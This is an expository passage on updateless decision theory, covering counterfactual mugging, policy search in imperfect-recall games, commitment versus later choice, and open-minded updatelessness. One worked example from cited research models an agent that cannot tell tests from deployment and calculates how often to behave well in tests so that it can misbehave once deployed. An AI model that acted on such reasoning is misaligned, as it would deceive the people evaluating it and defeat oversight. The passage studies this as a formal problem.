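However, this gives 9/16 only if the monster cannot predict the agent better than the inductor can. A monster that could tell in advance which side of 1/4 the estimate was on would be prepared for every fight. The agent would then get 0 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.375, which is worse than never fighting.

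### Does high dimension help?

Gradient ascent can stop at a poor local optimum, but Diffractor expects it to do fairly well because a policy has so many entries. When there are thousands of directions to try, at least one may well improve a bad policy. This informal argument is based on experience with other large optimisation problems, and no theorem in the posts supports it.

The two-button game, in which pressing 1 in both rooms earns 100, pressing 2 in both earns 200 and anything else earns nothing, provides a simple test. Let x and y be the probabilities of pressing 2 in rooms A and B. Then

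EU = 100(1 − x)(1 − y) + 200xy.

The slope for x is 300y − 100, so the agent should press 2 more often in room A only if y is above 1/3. Similarly, it should increase y only if x is above 1/3. With small steps, gradient ascent reaches 200 if x + y starts above 2/3, but only 100 if it starts below. A random starting point leads to 100 with probability 2/9.

To see whether extra dimensions help, suppose the agent faces 30 separate copies of this game and earns the average payoff. The policy now has 60 entries. Each copy still has a 7/9 chance of reaching 200, so the expected payoff is about 178 out of 200. The chance that all 30 copies reach 200, which is the global optimum, is only about 1 in 1,900. Gradient ascent almost certainly stops at a policy that is only locally optimal but still quite good.

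The result is different if all the rooms belong to one game. Suppose there are 20 rooms and the agent earns 200 if it would press 2 in all of them, 100 if it would press 1 in all of them, and nothing otherwise. "Press 1 everywhere" remains a local maximum however many rooms there are. If every entry starts with the same probability of pressing 2, gradient ascent finds the better policy only if that probability is above 0.49, compared with 1/3 for two rooms. The slopes are also much smaller. When every probability is 1/2, the slope for each room is about 0.0002, compared with 50 in the two-room game.

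So how the policy's entries interact matters more than how many there are. High dimension helps when mistakes in different parts of the policy are independent, because each mistake then reduces the total by only a small fraction. It does not help when many entries must change together to improve the result.

### Keeping the utility earned elsewhere

An agent that has reached a history still needs some information about the other branches. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory, in which the agent maximises its worst-case expected utility over a set of environments, has an update rule that preserves this information. When the agent observes h, it keeps three things for each environment:

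- λ, the probability of reaching h in the first place;
- the environment from h onwards, updated in the usual way;
- b, the part of expected utility that comes from cases in which h does not happen.

It then chooses a continuation by the worst case of

λ · (expected utility after h) + b.

The example of the doctor with two possible strains shows why b matters. Drug X cures strain 1, drug Y cures strain 2, and the test is positive half the time whichever strain the patient has. Suppose her policy gives X after a positive test, and the test comes back negative. Then λ is ½ for both strains. The positive branch contributes ½ to her chance of a cure under strain 1 and nothing under strain 2.

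| Drug after a negative test | Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | ½ · 1 + ½ = 1 | ½ · 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Y | ½ · 0 + ½ = ½ | ½ · 1 + 0 = ½ | ½ |

She chooses Y, as the globally optimal policy requires. Without b, the two drugs would tie at 0, as before.

To calculate b, she needs to know her policy for the positive branch, but not her policy for anything after the negative test. If she wrongly believed that she would have given Y after a positive test, she would now choose X. She would then give X in both cases, with a worst case of 0. The update coordinates the two branches only if, in each branch, she is right about what she would do in the other.

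Since the rest of the policy enters the calculation only through λ and b, the agent may not need to know how it affects every observation on every branch. For each action at each history, it can store one number, the action's effect on its present expected utility. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would only need to know before the toss that paying after tails is worth 45 dollars more than refusing. It could learn such a number from experience. For example, someone may find that keeping secrets generally benefits them without knowing which people trust them as a result.

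This reduces the description to about |A||O|ⁿ numbers. The table compares the three descriptions for two actions and two observations.

| What the description records | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next observation under every policy | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.7 × 10³¹¹ | a number with 323 million digits |
| The effect of each entry on each observation | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
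| The effect of each entry on present expected utility | 64 | 2,048 | 2.1 billion |

These figures include only the numbers to store, not the computation needed to find them. The effects in the last row also hold only near one baseline policy, because expected utility is not affine. In the Surprise Game, for example, fighting more often helps at p = 0.1 but hurts at p = 0.4, so the agent has to recompute these effects as its policy changes.

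The last row still grows exponentially with n. If the agent could sort histories into a polynomial number of groups and treat each group's histories alike, the description would have polynomial size. Diffractor suggests this but has no principled method for choosing the groups. Grouping by the last few observations, as Golowich and colleagues do, is guaranteed to work only in ordinary environments. A predictor might respond to the differences that the grouping ignores.

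UDT1.01 is unfinished. The sequence page lists five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm was planned for the eighth. The published posts contain definitions, counts, small examples and informal arguments, but no complete algorithm, and therefore no proof of how fast it would run or how good its policies would be. The best source for proofs about local improvement is the work on games with imperfect recall, where expected utility is the same kind of polynomial.

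### Local equilibria and their complexity

Game theorists describe the result of a local search as an equilibrium between the player's information sets. The action at each information set is the best one available while the actions at the others stay fixed. This idea has two versions, which differ when the player may visit the same information set more than once.

In an equilibrium based on evidential decision theory (an EDT equilibrium), the player cannot gain by changing the probabilities at one information set for every visit to it. This corresponds to a locally optimal policy, with randomisation allowed. In an equilibrium based on causal decision theory (a CDT equilibrium), the player cannot gain by changing the probabilities on a single visit and keeping them the same on all others.

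Every globally optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CDT equilibria are exactly the points where expected utility does not slope upward in any allowed direction, which are called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points in optimisation. They are therefore the points where gradient ascent can stop.

A CDT equilibrium can be very poor, even when there is only one entry to choose. The driver with three crossings, who earns 6 only by leaving at the third, has an expected utility of 6c²(1 − c) if he continues with probability c. If his policy is to always exit, continuing once would only take him to the second crossing, where he would exit and earn nothing. "Always exit" is therefore a CDT equilibrium with a value of 0. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because changing c to 2/3 on every visit earns 8/9. Nor is it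 a local maximum, since any small positive c also earns more than 0. But the slope at c = 0 is zero, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves.

EDT equilibria avoid this trap but not the one in the two-button game. Tewolde and colleagues use a similarly structured game to show that both kinds of equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Pressing 1 in both rooms is still an equilibrium even if the payoff for pressing 2 in both rises from 200 to a million.

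The table shows how hard it is to find each kind of policy, measured against the size of the game tree. "Coarse precision" means the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows, and "fine precision" means it can shrink exponentially.

| Policy | Fine precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| Globally optimal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
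| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

The first row is the yes-or-no question of whether some policy reaches a target. The results for EDT equilibria assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without that limit, finding an EDT equilibrium to coarse precision is probably intractable too.

PLS contains problems that an algorithm can solve by making one improvement after another until no more are possible. Each step is quick, but there may be exponentially many steps. CLS is a subclass of PLS for problems where the quantities vary continuously, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller. Problems in CLS are probably easier than NP-complete ones, because none can be NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

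Deciding whether a policy can reach a target remains NP-complete even when the permitted error is a fixed share of the payoff range, as long as that share is below one eighth. At this coarse precision, an agent that settles for a local equilibrium can solve a tractable problem instead, but it loses any guarantee about the value of the result.

A somewhat stronger guarantee holds for identical players who must share a policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* proves that if no small change to the shared policy helps, then no single player can gain by changing alone, however large the change. The two taxis that toss coins are an example. If one is equally likely to choose either option, the other cannot improve on 1.5.

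Two taxis can still do better by changing their probabilities together. If one chooses the first option with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the expected payoff rises to 1.52, and continuing these changes raises it to 2. The paper shows that, outside some degenerate games, a local optimum of this kind is unstable under joint changes exactly when at least one player randomises. Distinguishing the taxis, for example by numbering them, would therefore let a local search escape the optimum.

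### Local search on large problems

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested local methods on 61 problems, some with more than ten million nodes. Besides gradient ascent, they used regret matching, which keeps a score, called regret, for each action at each information set. Regret measures how much better the action would have done than the player's actual choices. The player chooses actions in proportion to their positive scores. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative scores to zero after every step.

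Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that, with the reset and a suitable start, regret matching+ comes within ε of a KKT point after a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁴. Without the reset, the method can take exponentially many steps even when two players have the same payoffs, because the score of the one good action can become so negative that the players take exponentially long to try it again.

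In the 2026 experiments, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum finished on 28 per cent of the problems. Gradient ascent converged on 72 per cent and regret matching+ on 90 per cent. In the detailed results, the local methods found the global optimum whenever the solver had established it. On one problem with about 13,000 nodes, gradient ascent took 0.7 seconds and the solver took over four minutes.

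This supports the hope that local search often does well, but all of those cases were small enough for the global solver to finish. On a random problem with about 42,000 nodes, the solver had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time. Gradient ascent typically reached only 0.55 and regret matching 0.65. On a larger problem, in which a tester checks an agent's behaviour in simulation before deploying it, the local methods reached 8.54, while the solver had found only 6.41 when it ran out of time.

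One of the problem's simpler versions shows how a bad local maximum can arise from a single entry. Suppose the agent earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Before that, there is a 4/5 chance of a test, and after a passed test a 4/5 chance of one more. The agent cannot tell tests from deployment, and if it misbehaves in a test it gets nothing. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

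(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

Always misbehaving earns 2. From there, behaving well slightly more often earns less, because the agent gives up some reward but still fails almost every test. The best choice is g = 0.55, which earns 2.43. Gradient ascent reaches it from any starting point above about 0.02, so a random start nearly always works.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed an example in which gradient ascent and regret matching both converge to a point arbitrarily far below the optimum. An agent that reaches such a point may have no quick way to tell how far below the optimum it is. Deciding whether a game has any CDT equilibrium worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether all its EDT equilibria are worth at least that much.

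## Committing early or deciding later

An agent that cannot search every policy still has to decide when to fix its actions. If it fixes them at the start, a predictor will respond to the plan, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging. But the plan may be poor, because the agent has seen nothing yet and worked out very little. If it waits, it chooses with more knowledge, but the predictor may already have acted. Savage's two proverbs describe the extremes. An agent that tries to fill in a complete policy table at the start is following "look before you leap", while one that leaves each entry until it is needed is following "cross that bridge when you come to it".

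### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin toss with a fact of arithmetic. Omega looks up the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for the payment. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent the prize, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. In the example below, the payment is again 10 dollars and the prize is 100 dollars.

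An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of ½, so a promise to pay has an expected value of 45 dollars, as with the coin. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even expects only to lose 10 dollars by paying. Unlike the coin, which could have landed the other way, the digit could never have been odd. The expected value of 45 dollars reflects only the fact that the agent had not yet calculated the digit.

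*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why an agent might want to commit anyway. Suppose an AI that cannot calculate the digit has to write a program to play in its place, and the program will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even, so an agent willing to bet on unknown digits should accept. To be consistent, it would also have to pay when it plays for itself, even once the digit is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

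A commenter on the same post objected that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the question of what the agent would do after checking it and finding it even has no answer, because a correct check would find it odd. The difficulty disappears if the agent doesn't check and Omega predicts how it would respond to being told "the digit is even", because the agent's program gives a definite response to that input whether or not the statement is true. Omega could also feed in a false result as if it came from the agent's own calculation, but an agent that allows for this has to doubt its own arithmetic.

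### Observations that the table leaves out

A test result is a plannable observation, because the doctor can write down her response in advance. The result of a calculation can affect her action just as much. When she compared her options for the first morning with the weakening drug, she calculated 0.70 for treating and 0.80 for waiting, so she waited. She would have treated if treating had scored higher, but her table has no row for "the calculation gives 0.70". The calculation's result is an unplanned observation, meaning one that affects the agent's action although the agent fixed no response to it in advance.

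There are two corresponding trees. The contracted tree is the observation tree used so far, which branches only on plannable observations. The expanded tree also branches on what the agent believes after thinking, including its estimates of expected utility and its guesses about its own policy. A path through the expanded tree alternates between belief states and observations from the world.

Suppose the doctor does one calculation each morning, with 1,000 possible results. The contracted tree for a five-day course has 31 histories at which she acts. The expanded tree has 1,000 such histories on the first morning, 2 million on the second and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the fifth. The number of policies rises from 2³¹ to more than 2 to the power of 10¹⁶.

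Each history in the contracted tree corresponds to many points in the expanded one. If all 1,000 results are equally likely and 600 of them would lead her to treat after a positive test, then before the course starts she can say only that she will treat a positive test with probability 0.6. Her future behaviour looks random to her, although she never chooses at random.

A larger table doesn't remove the problem. To fill in the row "the calculation favours waiting by 0.10", the doctor has to know how far to trust such a result, which takes another calculation. The table has no rows for that calculation's results, and if she adds them, she needs a third calculation to fill them in, and so on. At some point she has to react to a result she hasn't planned for. Putting everything into her prior doesn't avoid this, because working out what a rich prior implies takes long computations, and she hasn't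 planned for their results either.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a further obstacle for agents that use logical inductors, algorithms that assign and revise probabilities for mathematical statements. To treat its later beliefs as observations, such an agent would need a probability for every belief state it might reach. But at any given time an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of its later beliefs is far longer than any of these. Demski and colleagues report an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that deals with this size problem, but say UDT needs more than this.

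According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, such an agent also has no proper prior to go back to. A Bayesian agent can ignore an observation by using the probabilities it held before, but a logical inductor's later beliefs do not come from updating one fixed distribution, so choosing by the prior has no clear meaning for it.

### The case for deciding later

The argument for waiting is that a later choice can depend on more information, including unplanned observations. Let V(a) be the expected utility of committing to action a now, and let L(a) be the agent's later estimate of the same action if it defers. The agent does not know L(a) yet, but it can form an expectation of it. The argument assumes that, for every action a,

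V(a) ≤ E[L(a)].

In words, acting now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to judge the same action worth. Since an average of maxima is never below the maximum of the averages, it follows that

max over a of V(a) ≤ max over a of E[L(a)] ≤ E[max over a of L(a)].

The last expression is the value the agent expects from choosing later. For example, suppose the doctor values treating at 0.6 and waiting at 0.5, and expects an evening reading to change the value of treating to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability. Choosing now gives 0.6. Choosing after the reading gives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65.

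The assumption fails if someone responds only to commitments that already exist. Suppose a weaker version of Omega cannot predict anything but can read contracts. It awards the prize only if the agent signed a promise to pay before the toss. Signing has an expected value of 45 dollars. If the agent doesn't sign, it will never get the prize, and paying on tails is worth ½ × (−10) = −5 dollars by its current estimate. Learning more later cannot make up for failing to sign. The game of Chicken is similar, since the first driver to throw away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

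The inequality also fails if the agent expects its later self to misjudge. Suppose the doctor now puts treating at 0.6 and waiting at 0.5, and knows that after a night shift she will underrate treatment and put it at 0.4. If she defers, she will wait, and lose 0.1 by her present estimate. An overconfident later self satisfies the inequality easily, because its estimates are too high, but it may still choose badly. The agent therefore also has to believe that its later estimates will be accurate on average.

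Ordinary counterfactual mugging can be a case of misjudgment too. A later self that has seen tails and counts only what happens next values paying at −10, while the earlier self values the policy of paying at +45. *Two Major Obstacles* gives an example in which the agent pays the predictor nothing. The agent learns a secret bit, then takes either 5 or 10 dollars. It also gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and a predictor who does not know the bit expects that the agent would have taken the 5 dollars if the bit had been 0.

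Suppose the reward is 100 dollars. An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes the 10 dollars and gets nothing more. If the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, and if it is 1, the agent can no longer change what it would have done at 0. A policy of taking the 5 dollars when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = 57.50 dollars on average. People do something similar when they refuse to say whether they know a secret even when they don't, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do.

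### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers studied this conflict before decision theorists applied it to programs. In the 1970s, the economist Peter Hammond analysed what he called sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later point, rules out the plans she would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. In counterfactual mugging, she foresees that she will refuse to pay after tails, so she rules out the plan to pay and gets 0. If someone offers before the toss to bind her to paying, she will accept at any price below 45 dollars.

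The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when considering a later point by itself. She pays after tails, and her expected gain is the full 45 dollars without a contract. A sophisticated chooser who pays 20 dollars for the same commitment has an expected gain of only 25 dollars.

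Sophisticated choice requires less of the agent's character than resolute choice, because she only has to predict her own later choices and never has to act against her current judgment. Resolute choice does better if she can keep to a plan and the plan is good. But if the doctor decides on day one to treat after a positive test, and on day two finds an arithmetic error in her reasoning, her earlier decision is not a reason to treat.

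Committing early and deciding later lead to the same choices, apart from ties, in problems that backward induction can solve, because the plan that is best at the start is also the one the agent wants to follow later. They differ when a predictor reads the policy, or when further thought changes the agent's view of the original plan.

UDT 1.1, Wei Dai's full policy selection, can be seen as resolute choice for the whole tree at once. No other policy has a higher expected value under the prior, and the agent needs no contracts. But the choice of policy then depends entirely on the prior. In the pi example, paying has an expected value of 100 − 110q, where q is the prior probability that the digit is even. The agent therefore pays whenever q is below 10/11, however certain it later becomes that the digit is even.

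### When an agent endorses its later choices

An agent that trusts its later choices has no reason to restrict them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study when an agent would want to rewrite its own future behaviour. They assume a fair environment, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. For example, a policy that rewires the agent to pay Omega is worth exactly as much as one under which the agent pays without being rewired.

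It follows immediately that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good equivalent without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single computation determines every action, so the agent has no later choice to trust. They want a result for an agent that cannot predict exactly what it will do later.

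UDT 1.0 comes closer to this because it chooses one action at a time. The first theorem about it assumes that if some policy does at least as well overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. The two-button game violates this condition, because pressing 2 in both rooms is best but changing the action in only one room looks bad. By excluding such cases, the theorem assumes most of its conclusion.

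A second theorem requires more reasoning by the agent. The agent knows that its later actions will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not what they will be. Each self-modification can change only one entry of the policy, and the entries must still be free of certain coordination problems. The agent must also expect the action its later self picks as best to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now. Under these conditions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

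The last condition is strong and close to the assumption behind deferring. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present all these results as mathematical sketches and do not claim that an agent with limited computation could meet the conditions.

### Outgrowing early mistakes

An agent may want to keep some early commitments and drop others. To choose, it can compare μ(h), the probability of reaching history h, with m(h), the influence of the action at h on some early observation. If μ(h) is larger, the agent should decide using what it now knows, and if m(h) is larger, it should keep the early commitment. This test is only approximate, because more utility may be at stake in one place than in the other.

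Early commitments become dangerous when their influence never fades. Suppose an agent's first, poorly considered beliefs include an environment that rewards one fixed policy and severely punishes any deviation. The influence is then high at every history. No later evidence can release the agent from that policy, because it can always suppose that its present situation exists only in a prediction and that deviating here would have been severely punished at the start.

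An agent outgrows its early mistakes only if they determine a shrinking share of its decisions. One precise version of this condition is that, along every infinite sequence of observations, the average of m(h)/μ(h) over the first n histories goes to 0 as n grows.

In strong locally affine environments, the influences on any one observation sum to at most 1, which comes close to guaranteeing this. If we weight each ratio m(h)/μ(h) by μ(h), the probability of reaching the history h, the probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the influences. The expected number of times influence exceeds probability is therefore at most 1.

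That is an average, and some unlikely sequences can be much worse. Suppose each test is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability of a given sequence halves with each test, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛ and so on. If the influences along one sequence are also ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, they add up to 1 but equal the probability at every step. The commitment would never stop influencing an agent on that sequence, although the chance of staying on it for 20 days is less than one in a million.

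We must still choose whose beliefs should determine what a commitment is worth. The agent's first self knows too little, while a recent self may know that the event is over and see no point in giving anything up for it. A reasonable compromise is to use the beliefs of the latest version of the agent that could still make the commitment and did not yet know the outcome. For effects on the future, that is the present self. In the pi example, it is the agent just before it learned the digit.

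Such a commitment need not be absolute. If refusing to pay Omega turned out to save someone's life, the present benefit could outweigh the 45 dollars, and the agent would refuse.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes committing after a limited amount of reasoning. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's much later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent can therefore benefit from further thought without losing the advantages of committing early.

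In the pi example, what the agent does depends on whether it can work out the digit before it chooses the policy. The table shows what it does when it is asked to pay and the digit is even. The times are invented.

| Reasoning before the agent commits | Digit that takes a second to calculate | Digit that takes an hour to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | pays | pays |
| A minute | refuses | pays |
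| A day | refuses | refuses |

An agent that commits after a tenth of a second gets the updateless answer in both cases, but its beliefs may be close to arbitrary. If it waits a day, its beliefs are better, but it knows too much to make the deal. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it includes no rule for when to stop. The agent also cannot use later thinking to pick a better policy unless the program it chose happens to allow this.

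A policy that covers every possible state of the later beliefs would again be enormous. *Predictable Exploration* suggests planning for only a few key beliefs. For example, the agent could divide the probability that the digit is even into ten ranges and choose an action for each. With two possible actions, that makes 1,024 policies. The post leaves open how to choose the key beliefs.

*Understanding Trust* gives an example in which an agent should respond to what it learns before the decisive moment. Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. The agent first sees some demonstration tosses. In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw. The agent should then estimate the chance of the outcome on which Omega asks for money, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. It should pay if eight out of eight tosses came up that way,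 since the estimate is 9/10, but refuse after ten out of ten, when the estimate is 11/12.

In the other version, the chance of getting the prize equals the agent's overall probability of paying, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent should therefore pay regardless of which demonstration it saw. So its decision should depend on the demonstration exactly when Omega's prediction does. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but they don't yet know how to design one.

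### Leaving room for new hypotheses

An early plan can also fail because the agent never thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken. Alice sees the other driver either dare or swerve, then makes her own choice. A normal opponent can predict what she will do. If she would dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would give way to a dare, he dares and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10.

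Alice at first thinks that every opponent is normal, so she commits to daring. Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers dare no matter what they predict. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. If the probability of a reckless opponent is p, the expected utility is −10p for daring and −1 for swerving, so Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10. With p = 1/2, swerving raises her expected utility from −5 to −1.

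However, others can exploit her open-mindedness. A normal opponent who foresees this can dare just to make her think of reckless drivers, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever changing it would allow such exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version because it follows the best policy under the revised prior.

Learning the digit of pi does not introduce a new hypothesis, so an open-minded agent still pays Omega after learning that the digit is even. It might refuse to pay if it thought for the first time of the opposite predictor, who rewards refusal, and its revised prior made that predictor likely enough.

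*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) considers what happens if a bad hypothesis is in the prior from the start. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to living in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse on Earth too, however much evidence it has that there are no such lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior contains many possibilities of this kind.

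In Demski's other example, Omega returns every week and uses the same digit of pi each time. By the original prior, every payment is as good a deal as the first, so an agent that follows UDT never stops paying. At 10 dollars a week, it pays 5,200 dollars over ten years for the sake of a case that is mathematically impossible.

One remedy is to update slowly. Each week, the agent applies UDT to a prior that includes everything it had learned up to an earlier, steadily advancing date. With a lag of ten weeks, it pays for about ten weeks and then stops. If Omega uses a new digit every week, the agent keeps paying, because it has not yet updated on the latest digit.

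However, stopping is a mistake according to the original prior, so the agent would prevent itself from stopping if it could. Demski replies that an agent at the start of its life has little reason to trust its own prior and may want to defer to a better one. He does not insist that rationality requires slow updating. But the example shows that UDT can prevent an agent from learning, and without learning the agent cannot know that it is facing Omega.

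*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) makes a more concrete proposal, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, it acts on its updated beliefs. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

Suppose "even" and "odd" are separate hypotheses. In the pi example, the agent loses 10 dollars by paying if "even" is true and gains 100 if "odd" is true. It refuses because paying would leave it worse off under "even". Now add a second game with the roles reversed, in which Omega asks for money if the digit is odd. Under either hypothesis, the agent gains 90 dollars by paying in both games, so it pays. Its choice therefore depends on how it divides its prior. If a single hypothesis covered both values of the digit, the agent would presumably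 average over them and pay in the original game as well.
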